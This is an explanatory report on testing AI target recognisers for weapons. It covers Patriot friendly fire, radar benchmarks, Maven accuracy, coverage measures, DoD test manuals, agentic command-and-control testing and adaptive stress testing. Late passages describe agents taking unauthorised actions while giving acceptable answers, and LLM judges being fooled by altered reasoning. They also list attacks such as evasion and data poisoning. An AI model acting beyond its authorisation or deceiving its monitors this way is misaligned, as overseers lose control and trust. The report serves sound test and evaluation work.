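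The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles by Patriot air defence batteries in the 2003 Iraq war, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot crews also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Friendly fire therefore accounted for two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report.

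The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. The classification criteria were very broad because engineers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification query, most likely because of a power failure that was not indicated in the cockpit. The battery had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted query. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about other traffic in the area.

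The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command gave a shorter explanation, finding that the failed identification equipment led to the mistake. A working reply would have prevented the shooting, but the British list is more useful to a tester because it includes criteria and procedures that would endanger the next aircraft whose equipment failed. The British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from both countries' personnel. However, the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

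Tests had already revealed Patriot's weakness, unlike the Mark 6's dependence on latitude. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Later software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the warning did not reach the people who trained the crews. The Defense Science Board likewise says the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises. More testing would have been of limited use if nobody acted on the results.

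The number of friendly aircraft also mattered. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine missile engagements. Two losses in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. If every friendly flight ran that risk, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have about a 95% chance of ending without a shoot-down. This is only a rough guide, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery. The two losses give a failure rate of 18% per engagement but 0.005% per flight, so a reviewer should ask which denominator a reported failure rate uses.

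### Standard and extended conditions

Radar researchers tried early on to list the changes that might disrupt a target recogniser. In the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected radar images of military vehicles for the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. They used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's flight path into one detailed image. This radar works at night and through cloud, but a tank appears in the images mainly as a pattern of bright reflections from plates and corners, and the pattern changes with the viewing angle.

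Researchers on the programme used the term "operating condition" for anything that could alter the image, such as the direction of a tank's turret, the angle of the radar, or whether the tank stands on grass or under trees. In *standard* operating conditions the test images closely resemble the training images, and in *extended* ones at least one condition differs substantially from training. In the usual standard test, a model trains on images taken with the radar pointed down at 17° and is scored on images taken at 15°. A common extended test raises the angle to 30° or uses a different variant of the same vehicle.

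*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern methods are right nearly 99% of the time under standard conditions. Accuracy usually falls under extended conditions, especially at steep angles. The public MSTAR images are of little use for measuring this drop, because most were taken at 15° or 17° and some vehicle types are missing at other angles.

The 99% figure may itself be too high. Most of the public images come from a single location, and Liu and colleagues note a correlation between the vehicles and their backgrounds. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising the background.

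A list of operating conditions is still very useful, but few people writing one would think to include "the field where this vehicle was parked".

### The Air Force's confident model

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recogniser. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the developers first gave it data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second sensor's data, the recogniser was right about 25% of the time.

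According to Simpson, the 90% figure was the model's confidence in its answers, and this worried him more than its low accuracy. People sometimes misreport the figure as the testers' estimate of the model's accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, his account does not show which change reduced accuracy the most. It also gives no sample size and no accuracy figure for the original conditions.

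The way a classifier calculates its confidence helps to explain how this can happen. The model computes a raw score for each possible label, then usually converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the raw score for label i. If the example munition's recogniser has only two labels, "armoured vehicle" and "other", its confidence depends on the difference between their scores. A difference of 2.2 gives

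1 / (1 + e⁻²·²) = 0.90.

A tank on sand and a barn roof in low sun may both produce a difference of 2.2. The formula only compares the labels with each other and does not measure how much the image resembles the training images, so an image unlike them can still get a high score.

Developers can check whether a model's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are correct. If the model is overconfident, they can rescale its scores using images they kept out of training, but the correction is only dependable for images like those.

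Confidence can also become misleading when the objects look the same as before but their proportions change. Suppose half the objects in the desert tests are armoured vehicles. The recogniser responds to a pattern that appears in 90% of them and in 10% of other objects. When it finds the pattern, the probability that the object is an armoured vehicle is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

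Over farmland, suppose only one object in 20 is an armoured vehicle. The probability becomes

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

If the pattern also appears in 30% of the other objects there, because harvesters resemble tanks more than rocks do, the probability falls to 0.14. The recogniser would report 90% confidence in all three cases unless someone adjusted its scores for the new surroundings. A rule that let the munition attack only when confidence exceeded 85% would therefore permit attacks in all three cases.

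### Maven in the snow

The best-known public figures for a system in military use concern Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in images and other data. In 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow.

These figures suggest that snow can halve a recogniser's success rate, but they include no sample size and no result for the soldiers in snow. If the soldiers' rate had also halved, from 84% to 42%, snow would have affected people and software in the same proportion, perhaps because it covered the tanks. A rate still near 84% would point more clearly to a fault in the software. The figures also do not show how often Maven labelled something else as a tank.

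The Air Force and Maven figures are both dated. According to Air Force Times, the Pentagon has since made Maven an official programme of record and pushed for its adoption across the armed services. Maven's current accuracy in snow could be higher or lower than 30%.

### A newer radar benchmark

More recent evidence comes from ATRNet-STAR, a public dataset that Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built to replace MSTAR. It has 194,324 radar images of 40 types of vehicle in five scenes, taken with the radar angled down at 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°. MSTAR centres the vehicle in each image, but in ATRNet-STAR it can appear off-centre, as it might in practice. The vehicles cover most civilian categories (*SAR-GTR*, 2025), so the results do not translate directly to tanks.

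In tests of 15 recognition methods across seven experimental settings, methods that had done well on older datasets performed poorly when the scene and viewing angle changed. A score near 99% on MSTAR was therefore poor evidence that a method would work in a new place.

Comparing a method's MSTAR score with its ATRNet-STAR score would exaggerate the effect of new surroundings. ATRNet-STAR has four times as many vehicle types, so random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time instead of 10%. A fairer comparison keeps the vehicles the same and changes only the scene or the angle. ATRNet-STAR is large enough to allow this, but MSTAR mostly was not.

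Larger models seem to help. Liu and colleagues found that a foundation model, which is trained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to a particular task, did better than the other methods. They take this as evidence that large datasets are valuable. They also say that recognition is still difficult under complex conditions, and that accurate and robust recognition in an open world remains unsolved.

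A model can be more accurate than another in both familiar and new scenes without narrowing the gap between them. In an invented example, a small model is right 85% of the time in familiar scenes and 45% in new ones, while a large model is right 95% and 55% of the time. The large model is more accurate in both, but a lawyer who saw only the result for familiar scenes and expected it to hold in new ones would overestimate accuracy by 40 points with either model.

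It is also hard to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of the variety in its training images. If a large model does well over farmland because its training included farmland, the improvement may not extend to a coast. A model that runs well in a laboratory may also need more computing power than a small munition can carry.

### Drones that lose their radio link

The war in Ukraine ought to be the best source of field evidence on autonomous weapons, because jamming gives both sides a strong reason to use them. An operator steering a drone by radio may lose control of it near the target, but the drone may still be able to finish the attack if it can recognise the target itself.

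Manufacturers' public statements are encouraging but vague. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". This is useful for knowing where the maker trusts the technology, but it includes no success rate, and a seller has a commercial interest in saying the weapons work.

Even a measured hit rate would be easy to misread. Suppose, again with invented figures, that operators hit the target in 80% of flights when the radio link works, but jamming leaves the link working in only a quarter of flights. They would hit in

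0.25 × 0.80 = 20%

of flights overall. An autonomous drone that hit in 50% of flights, with or without jamming, would be a huge improvement for the soldiers using it. Its recogniser could nevertheless be much worse than a person at choosing targets. The extra hits would come from not needing the radio.

Field reports would have to separate flights that never reached a target from flights in which the recogniser failed to find one or chose the wrong object. Wrong choices are especially hard to count because, if the drone destroys itself after losing its link, there may be no picture of what it hit.

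### Which failures become public

These cases cannot show how often test results fail to predict field performance, because each became public for a particular reason. Official inquiries rarely examine weapons that perform in war much as they did in trials. The Defense Science Board's report covers Patriot's successes against missiles partly because the friendly-fire losses had drawn attention to the system.

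Secrecy makes the sample even less representative. King and colleagues could examine the M85 trial because Norway was unusually open about it. Most manufacturers and governments do not publish their test data. The Air Force figure comes from a general's public remarks. Research benchmarks are easier to inspect, but people who build a new one have some interest in showing that existing methods perform poorly on it.

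Results kept secret could include worse failures or many successes. A reviewer of the example munition can reasonably conclude that a fall from above 90% to 50% or lower is possible in new surroundings, but these cases don't show how likely that is for this munition.

### Finding the cause

Nobody had listed any of the physical causes before the failure either. The Navy's tests in the 1920s did not compare latitudes, and the Norwegian trial did not reproduce the way Israel fired its shells in Lebanon. But physical causes are easier to investigate after a failure, because someone can take the weapon apart. Crews could switch off the Mark 6's magnetic feature and see whether the early explosions stopped. The Norwegian trial indicated that M85 failures rose significantly when the shell spun faster than about 160 turns a second, a finding that could be used to set a limit on the propellant charge.

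Patriot was a software problem in part, but investigators could read its classification criteria and see that they were too broad.

Investigators can establish that a learned recogniser is less accurate in snow without discovering what it relied on when there was no snow. It might have relied on the tank's shadow, its tracks, or the colour of the ground. Investigators can edit the images, for example by removing the shadow, and see whether the answer changes. This works well for testing a feature, but someone must first suspect that the feature matters. If the shadow does matter and the developers retrain the recogniser on images without it, the new recogniser may depend on something else.

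Once the Navy knew that latitude affected the Mark 6, it could use magnetic charts to predict where else the exploder would malfunction. If the example munition mistakes a barn for a tank and strikes it, its engineers have no similar chart for predicting which other barns it will mistake for tanks.

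## Choosing test conditions when not all can be tested

With no chart of where a recogniser will fail, testers have to choose their test conditions partly by judgement. They begin by describing the operating envelope as a list of factors and dividing each factor into a few levels. A list for the example munition might be:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Ground | desert, farmland, town, snow |
| Light | overcast, high sun, low sun, dusk |
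| Camouflage | none, netting, branches, mud |
| Nearby objects | none, rocks, farm machinery, lorries |
| Camera angle below the horizon | 20°, 40°, 60°, 80° |

Five factors with four levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Showing a reliability of 0.90 at 80% confidence takes 16 trials without a failure, so showing it separately in every combination would take 16,384 flights. At 20 flights a day, that is more than two years of flying. A sixth factor with four levels would increase this to nearly nine years.

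Each entry on the list also covers a range of conditions, and a weapon may perform differently within that range. Testers have to divide the height of the sun into bands, for example, and a recogniser that works with the sun 15° above the horizon may fail at 3°, although both count as low sun. Narrower bands reduce this problem but increase the number of combinations to test.

### Testing every pair

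Software testers have long had the same difficulty, and one of their methods for dealing with it is combinatorial testing. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a series of studies in which one or two input parameters caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Tests that together include every pair of levels should therefore trigger most faults of this sort.

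The munition's five factors form ten pairs of factors, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 160 in all. Every flight sets all five factors at once and so includes ten of the 160. At least 16 flights are necessary, and a suitable array of exactly 16 includes every pair once. A smaller array, for three factors with two levels each, shows how this works:

| Flight | Ground | Light | Camouflage |
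|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Overcast | None |
| 2 | Desert | Low sun | Netting |
| 3 | Snow | Overcast | Netting |
| 4 | Snow | Low sun | None |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, so four flights cover every pair that eight would, but none of the four combines snow, low sun and netting.

Test sets that engineers choose by judgement often miss combinations that a covering array would include. Kuhn and colleagues describe nearly 7,500 tests of NASA spacecraft software that still did not include every pair of settings. At the train maker Bombardier Transportation, engineers' hand-written tests included on average 78.6% of pairs and 57% of three-way combinations.

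An array of pairs has gaps too. The 16 flights include 160 of the 640 three-way combinations and only 16 of the 1,024 full ones. (Including every three-way combination would take 64 flights.)

A more serious problem is that the method suits ordinary software better than a recogniser. If a pair of inputs triggers a fault in ordinary code, the code usually fails every time that pair occurs, so one test is enough. The recogniser gets a different image on every flight, so it may fail on only some of the flights with a given pair of conditions. If it fails on 20% of them, a single flight has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while 14 flights with that pair have about a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. Running 14 arrays would take 224 flights, which is still a small fraction of 16,384. Testers should rearrange the levels between arrays so that later flights test new three-way combinations.

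When a flight fails, testers have to find out why. Kuhn and colleagues describe comparing failed tests with passed ones. In ordinary software, a combination that also appears in a passed test cannot have caused the failure by itself. But the 16-flight array includes each pair only once, so the other 15 flights contain none of the ten pairs in the failed one, and the comparison cannot rule any of them out. Testers need extra flights to distinguish between them, and for a recogniser even a pass only makes a pair a less likely cause.

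An array also does not measure the failure rate in use, because it gives each level of a factor a quarter of the flights, however rarely that level occurs. A programme office should therefore not use 16 array flights without a failure to claim a reliability of 0.90.

Finally, the method cannot find a fault that depends on a factor nobody listed. The munition's list includes farm machinery but not metal roofs, so the munition could pass tests of all 160 pairs even if its recogniser mistakes a barn roof in low sun for a tank. The US Navy could have tested every pair on a list of depths, speeds and target sizes without learning that its torpedo exploder's performance depended on latitude.

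### Comparing the data a model learned from with the data it will meet

For a learned system, testers can check the training images for missing combinations as well as the test flights. Coverage is the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a set of tests or data includes. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it for a dataset D as

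CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations of t levels, Dₜ is the set of those that appear in D, and the bars mean the number of items in a set.

Many valid combinations hardly ever occur in practice, so a low score may not matter. A related measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, compares two datasets with each other instead. If S is the training data and T is the data from the place of use, it is

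SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|.

The numerator counts the combinations that appear in T but not in S. The result is the share of combinations in the new place that were absent from the model's training data, so a high figure is bad.

Testers can count the label, such as tank or harvester, as one of the factors. Suppose the munition's training images show tanks only in desert and harvesters only on farmland. A model could score perfectly in training by learning to tell sand from crops. If the munition then flies over farmland with both tanks and harvesters, one of the two pairs it meets there (tank, farmland) is new, and the measure is 1/2. A checklist of single levels would miss this gap because both objects and both kinds of ground appear in the training images.

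Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a talk with the same title as the 2022 paper, give a well-known example of this mistake. A classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow instead, because its training images lacked combinations such as a husky in snow.

### Aircraft in Northern and Southern California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), from Virginia Tech and NIST, introduced the set difference measure and illustrated it with the problem of moving a model from one dataset to another. The model had to detect whether satellite images from California contained an aircraft. Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, repeated the comparison and reported more of the numbers.

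The dataset has 32,000 colour images, each 20 pixels square. A quarter of them contain an aircraft. Of the 32,000 images, 21,151 came from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. The images came with almost no record of the conditions, so the researchers computed 12 factors from the images themselves: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each factor into three levels. Pairing each level of each factor with each of the two labels, "aircraft" and "no aircraft", gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

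| | Southern images | Northern images |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs missing from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

Ahamed and colleagues trained a model on the southern images that was right 98% of the time on southern images but 92.19% of the time on northern ones, so its error rate nearly quadrupled, from 2% to 7.8%. A model trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy when tested on southern ones. The southern set was larger but worse for training, apparently because its images were less varied.

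According to *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by researchers from the same two institutions, the coverage measure could have predicted this result. The measure does point in the right direction, but the experiment contains only two transfers, between one pair of regions, and many other differences between north and south would have matched the outcome equally well. A stronger test would calculate the measure for dozens of pairs of places before anyone measured accuracy. The 12% figure also cannot be converted into an expected loss of accuracy, which a lawyer reviewing a weapon would want to know.

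Ahamed and colleagues then tried to repair the southern model by adding some northern images to its training. They compared images that filled gaps in coverage with the same number of images picked at random:

| Northern images added | Accuracy, images chosen to fill gaps | Accuracy, images chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.19% | 92.19% |
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
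| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

Most of the improvement came from having any northern images at all. Choosing them by coverage added at most about 1.6 percentage points, and that figure may overstate the benefit. The added images were taken from the northern test set, so choosing by coverage removed images with unfamiliar combinations and may have left an easier test than random selection did. Still, a few hundred northern images improved performance a great deal, which is encouraging for an army that can get them.

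### Later coverage experiments

The 2022 paper compared test images within a dataset. According to the 2024 talk, models were more accurate on images whose combinations had all appeared in training than on images with at least one new combination. This is better evidence than the California case because that case relies on a single pair of regions.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman also investigated which factors belong on the list. Using RarePlanes, another collection of aircraft images, they left some levels out of training to see whether performance suffered. Landscape type, time of day and image resolution all had statistically significant effects on a combined score for missed aircraft and false alarms. Season was borderline, and the camera's angle had no clear effect. A tester should still be careful about taking angle off the munition's list, because viewing angle mattered a good deal in ATRNet-STAR's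 radar images of vehicles. The right list probably depends on the sensor and the range of angles as well as the target.

These measures record whether a combination is present but not how often, so one blurred image of a tank in snow counts as much as a thousand clear ones. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of how frequency affects the performance of several older kinds of machine learning. Uneven data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. A programme office therefore cannot assume that balancing the munition's training images across every combination will improve the recogniser.

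### The Pentagon's rules on test data

The Pentagon has written some of these ideas into policy. DoD's Manual 5000.101 (2024), which took effect in December 2024, governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It names combinatorial testing as one of the methods testers can use, and it distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Fitting the model |
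| Validation | The same population as the training data | Checking the learning and tuning the model's settings |
| Test | Often the same population again | Finding the finished model's capabilities and limits |
| Independent test | New examples, some like the training data and some unlike it | Judging performance in operations |

Developers and testers share the ordinary test set, which for the munition might come from the same desert flights as the training images. The testers must withhold the independent test set from the developers, and it must share no examples with the other three sets. It must also represent operations and allow for erroneous inputs.

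The requirement for an independent test set is probably the manual's most useful rule for the munition, but its value depends on the source of the unfamiliar examples. Under the manual, testers build the set from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. If a planner left villages out of the scenario, they could be missing from the independent test too. Withholding the images also becomes less effective each time the set is used. If the developers submit 20 versions of the recogniser and keep the one that scores best, part of its lead will be luck. The manual provides for the set to grow over time, and adding new images would reduce the effect of repeated testing.

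Testers must also define what counts as adequate testing. The manual gives two measures as examples. One is how similar the test data are to the training data, because testing on near-copies of the training data shows little. The other is which combinations of features are present in the test data compared with the operating environment, which is nearly what the set difference measure calculates. The manual sets no minimum for either, so one programme could accept 70% coverage as adequate and another could require 95%.

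It also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, both across its operating envelope and when the system leaves that envelope. No coverage measure provides this evaluation.

The manual does not govern developmental testing, which the Pentagon covered in a separate guidebook in February 2025. A programme that ignores the guidebook's advice could reach operational testing with gaps still in its training images.

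### Measuring likeness to a place nobody has photographed

The set difference measure needs data from where the weapon will be used, and an army often has none. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) points out that collecting images for a new mission may mean flying over hostile territory within range of enemy fire, and that armies can seldom collect as many images on a battlefield as image recognition needs.

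Planners can look for gaps in the training data by using descriptions instead of images. They can use maps, weather records and intelligence reports to work out that the munition will probably meet tanks on farmland under low winter sun, then check whether the training records include that combination. Ahamed and colleagues note that such records can stand in for features of the images, as the time of day does for brightness and shadow. Planners can then list the known gaps, but they will miss any that the maps and records do not describe, such as an unusual roofing material.

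If a reconnaissance aircraft brings back even a few images, analysts can measure how far they are from the training images. One of the measures that Cody and colleagues use is the Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over the same n categories, it is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For example, if 90% of the munition's training images show sand and 10% show vegetation, and these proportions are reversed in the new place, the distance is about 0.63. The coverage measure would show no gap, because both kinds of ground appear in the training images.

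Cody and colleagues connect distance with error through a rough inequality:

error in the new place ≤ error in the old place + distance + a constant,

where the constant depends on things like the complexity of the model. This sets a ceiling on the error but does not predict it. If the recogniser ignores the ground and looks only at the turret, a change from sand to vegetation may do no harm. On the other hand, a sticker that fools the recogniser may barely change the image. A fuller comparison also needs labels. Unlabelled photographs can show that the new place looks different, but someone has to establish which of the large angular objects in them are tanks.

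Another result in the same paper shows that common sense can misjudge how alike two test conditions are. A classifier trained to detect faults in a hydraulic actuator, a device that uses fluid pressure to move a part, was 98% accurate on the actuator that supplied its training data. After engineers took that actuator apart and rebuilt it, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing. Few people would have listed the reassembled machine as a new environment. The researchers raised accuracy to almost 90% by adapting the model with methods for transferring what it had learned.

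The 2024 talk considers what an organisation should do if it has a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. It can use the model if it covers Arctic conditions well enough, but should use another if that one covers them better. Otherwise, it can collect or synthesise data to fill the gaps, or have a person supervise the system in those conditions. This order of choices is sensible for most software, but nobody confirms the example munition's targets, so human supervision would require redesigning the weapon or using it differently.

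### Why an enemy defeats averages

An average success rate depends on the mix of conditions, and an enemy who knows the weapon's weaknesses can choose the mix. In the earlier experiment with ground and light, the munition's average success rate over the four combinations was 74%. But tank crews who have learned that it performs poorly on snow in low sun can cross snowfields at dawn, which lowers its success rate to 20%.

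Making the bad condition rare in the test plan hides the danger. If planners expect snow in low sun on only 1% of flights, and the success rate elsewhere is 98%, the average is

0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.972.

The enemy can make that 1% of conditions occur for most of the war. Kuhn and colleagues make the same point about computer security, where attackers look for rare inputs because testers are less likely to have tried them.

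Testers should report the worst condition as well as the average, though chance makes the worst result hard to interpret. Suppose a munition's true success rate is 90% in each of 16 conditions, and testers fly it five times in each. There is about a 74% chance that at least one condition will show three successes or fewer and look like a weakness. Testers should therefore fly more trials in the conditions that look worst, because a real weakness will persist.

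It also makes sense to look for failures first in conditions an enemy can easily arrange. Tank crews can wait for low sun, hang netting or park beside harvesters, but they cannot make it snow. Testers acting as the enemy should be free to try conditions that are not on the list of factors, since real tank crews will not be limited to it.

The manual requires live-fire testing to include attacks on the AI itself. It lists evasion (altering what the system senses to fool it), data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), interrogation (querying the system to learn about it) and extraction (retrieving information from it). Interrogation and extraction are real risks for the example munition, because an enemy who recovers one unexploded copy could show its recogniser thousands of pictures in a laboratory and learn what fools all the others. A coverage report also needs protection, because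 it would show an enemy which conditions the developers never tried.

### Systems with open-ended inputs

All these methods depend on someone being able to list the factors. DoD's manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the munition's recogniser did. It excludes reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error towards a reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. DoD says it will update the manual when test procedures for them mature. Such systems are still subject to operational testing under other rules, but the manual does not give their testers procedures to follow.

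The department is already acquiring agentic AI systems. Such a system pursues an objective over many steps, deciding which databases to search and which tools to use, and it may remember earlier sessions. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and it promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask what rigorous testing can mean for such systems.

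One example shows why a list of levels works badly here. An agent that helps to allocate forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes reassigning the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs into classes might put both under "unit reassignment" and check only one. Only the second is dangerous, because it leaves the attacking force unscreened, but the category does not distinguish it from the first.

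The agent's freedom to gather information also makes test conditions harder to compare. If testers change the weather in a scenario and the agent responds by consulting different sensors, the testers cannot easily tell whether a worse answer came from the weather or from the agent's choice of sensors.

Repeated trials are harder to interpret too, because each step feeds the next. An invented agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without an error only

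0.99⁵⁰ = 61%

of the time, if errors were independent and it never corrected itself. Real errors are probably not independent, and an agent with a memory may behave differently next week although nobody has changed its software.

Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions behind established test methods, including that testers can specify the inputs, that repeated trials sample a stable process, and that a human operator can intervene in time. They argue that agentic systems weaken all eight. Since the evidence cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe, they propose ten narrower claims that testers might support. They leave out human supervision, which would need a different kind of study.

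One narrower claim is that the agent works within a declared mission. Testers would sample scenarios from that declaration and report how much of it they covered, much as developers of self-driving cars test within a stated set of roads, speeds and weather. This would restore a defined total against which to measure coverage, but Richard and colleagues acknowledge that a contested battlefield is harder to describe than a road network, and that cars do not face an enemy trying to push them outside the described conditions.

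They also propose judging the whole sequence of steps, since an agent can take an unauthorised action and still give an acceptable final answer. People cannot read every record, so testers may use another language model as a judge, which also needs testing. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

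Another proposal is to check consequential actions against fixed rules before the agent can carry them out. For example, a checker could block any order that reassigns a screening unit unless an officer has authorised it. This seems the most promising of the three proposals, because testers can try to break one precise rule without foreseeing everything the agent might read. But someone has to think of the rule first, and a commander's broad instruction to "protect the main attack" is too vague for a checker to enforce.

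These proposals are supported mostly by argument. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen experts found through personal contacts. Classified programmes may already have better methods. The team inferred the weaknesses by comparing the practices with the properties of agents, without testing an agent. The methods they borrow from other fields, including self-driving cars, have not yet been tried in command and control.

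## Using simulation where live tests are impossible

A tester who suspects that the example munition will dive on combine harvesters in low winter sun may be unable to test this with a live flight. Her range may get no snow, and the harvest ends months before winter starts. She can still model the harvester, snow and sun on a computer and fly a simulated munition over them.

Testers also simulate because live shots are expensive. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) also cites missions that are too large or dangerous to stage and enemy weapons that the testers do not have. Rare failures would take too long to measure with live flights. To show with 95% confidence that the munition strikes the wrong object in fewer than one flight in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000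 flights without a wrong strike. That would take 41 years at 20 flights a day, or three and a half days in a simulator that ran one flight a second.

Under US law, simulation alone does not count as operational testing, so testers usually combine it with real equipment. They call the parts of such a test live, virtual or constructive. In the live part, real people operate real equipment. In the virtual part, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In the constructive part, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment.

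A crew might launch a real munition towards a column of simulated tanks, some steered by soldiers at consoles and some following a script. A camera cannot detect simulated tanks, so the testers would have to draw them into its image, and the result would depend partly on how well they were drawn.

### Who decides that a simulator is good enough

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines the three steps in its title. Verification checks that a simulator matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a particular use. Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for that use. If officials accredit a simulator to predict the munition's range, they must accredit it again before anyone uses it to predict what the recogniser will attack.

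Under Manual 5000.102, planners first name the outputs they will compare. For the munition, these might be the share of tanks it detects and its miss distance. Planners then list the conditions they will vary and any fixed conditions that could still affect the result. The accreditation plan sets out in advance how closely the outputs must match.

The testers then fly the real weapon and run the simulator under the same conditions. They are not allowed to validate the simulator with data that engineers used to build or adjust it, because it would be expected to match that data. Engineers use any differences between the two results to improve the simulator. They then use it to predict the next live test and compare the results again.

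Suppose the simulator predicts that the munition will find a tank on 90% of flights at noon and 85% in low sun. Testers then fly it 40 times in each condition, and it finds the tank 36 times at noon and 24 times in low sun. The noon result matches the predicted 90%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 97%, so the simulator could still be wrong by several points. The low-sun result is 60%, with an interval from about 43% to 75%. The predicted 85% is well outside that interval, so something in the simulated low sun is wrong.

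Running the simulator more often would not correct this error. The Department of Defense distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as results accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. A million simulated flights in low sun would give a very precise estimate of what happens in the simulator, but any difference between the simulator and real flight would remain.

The operational test agency accredits simulators for operational testing, and the live-fire test organisations accredit them for live-fire testing. For the largest programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the simulation strategy and analyses the results independently. Accreditation must come before the simulated runs used as evidence, unless the Director grants a waiver.

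The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain. An accurate model of an enemy tank on accurate terrain can still produce an unrealistic image if the lighting is wrong, so the munition's accreditation plan would also need to cover the realism of the image.

### Searching for failures

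Even a fast simulator cannot run every combination of conditions, and random runs mostly repeat easy cases. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search program to look for runs that fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to test an aircraft collision avoidance system.

A simulated flight proceeds in small time steps. At each step, the simulator would normally draw random disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a patch of glare or some noise in the camera. The search program chooses the disturbances itself. At the end of the run it receives a score, which can be written as

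score = Σₜ ln p(xₜ) + B if the weapon fails,
score = Σₜ ln p(xₜ) − d if it does not.

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, p(xₜ) is its probability, B is a bonus for finding a failure, and d measures how far the run was from failure. For the munition, d could be the gap between the recogniser's score for a harvester and the score at which the munition would attack. The program uses each run's score to choose better disturbances in later runs, often by reinforcement learning. The distance term lets it make progress before it has found any failures.

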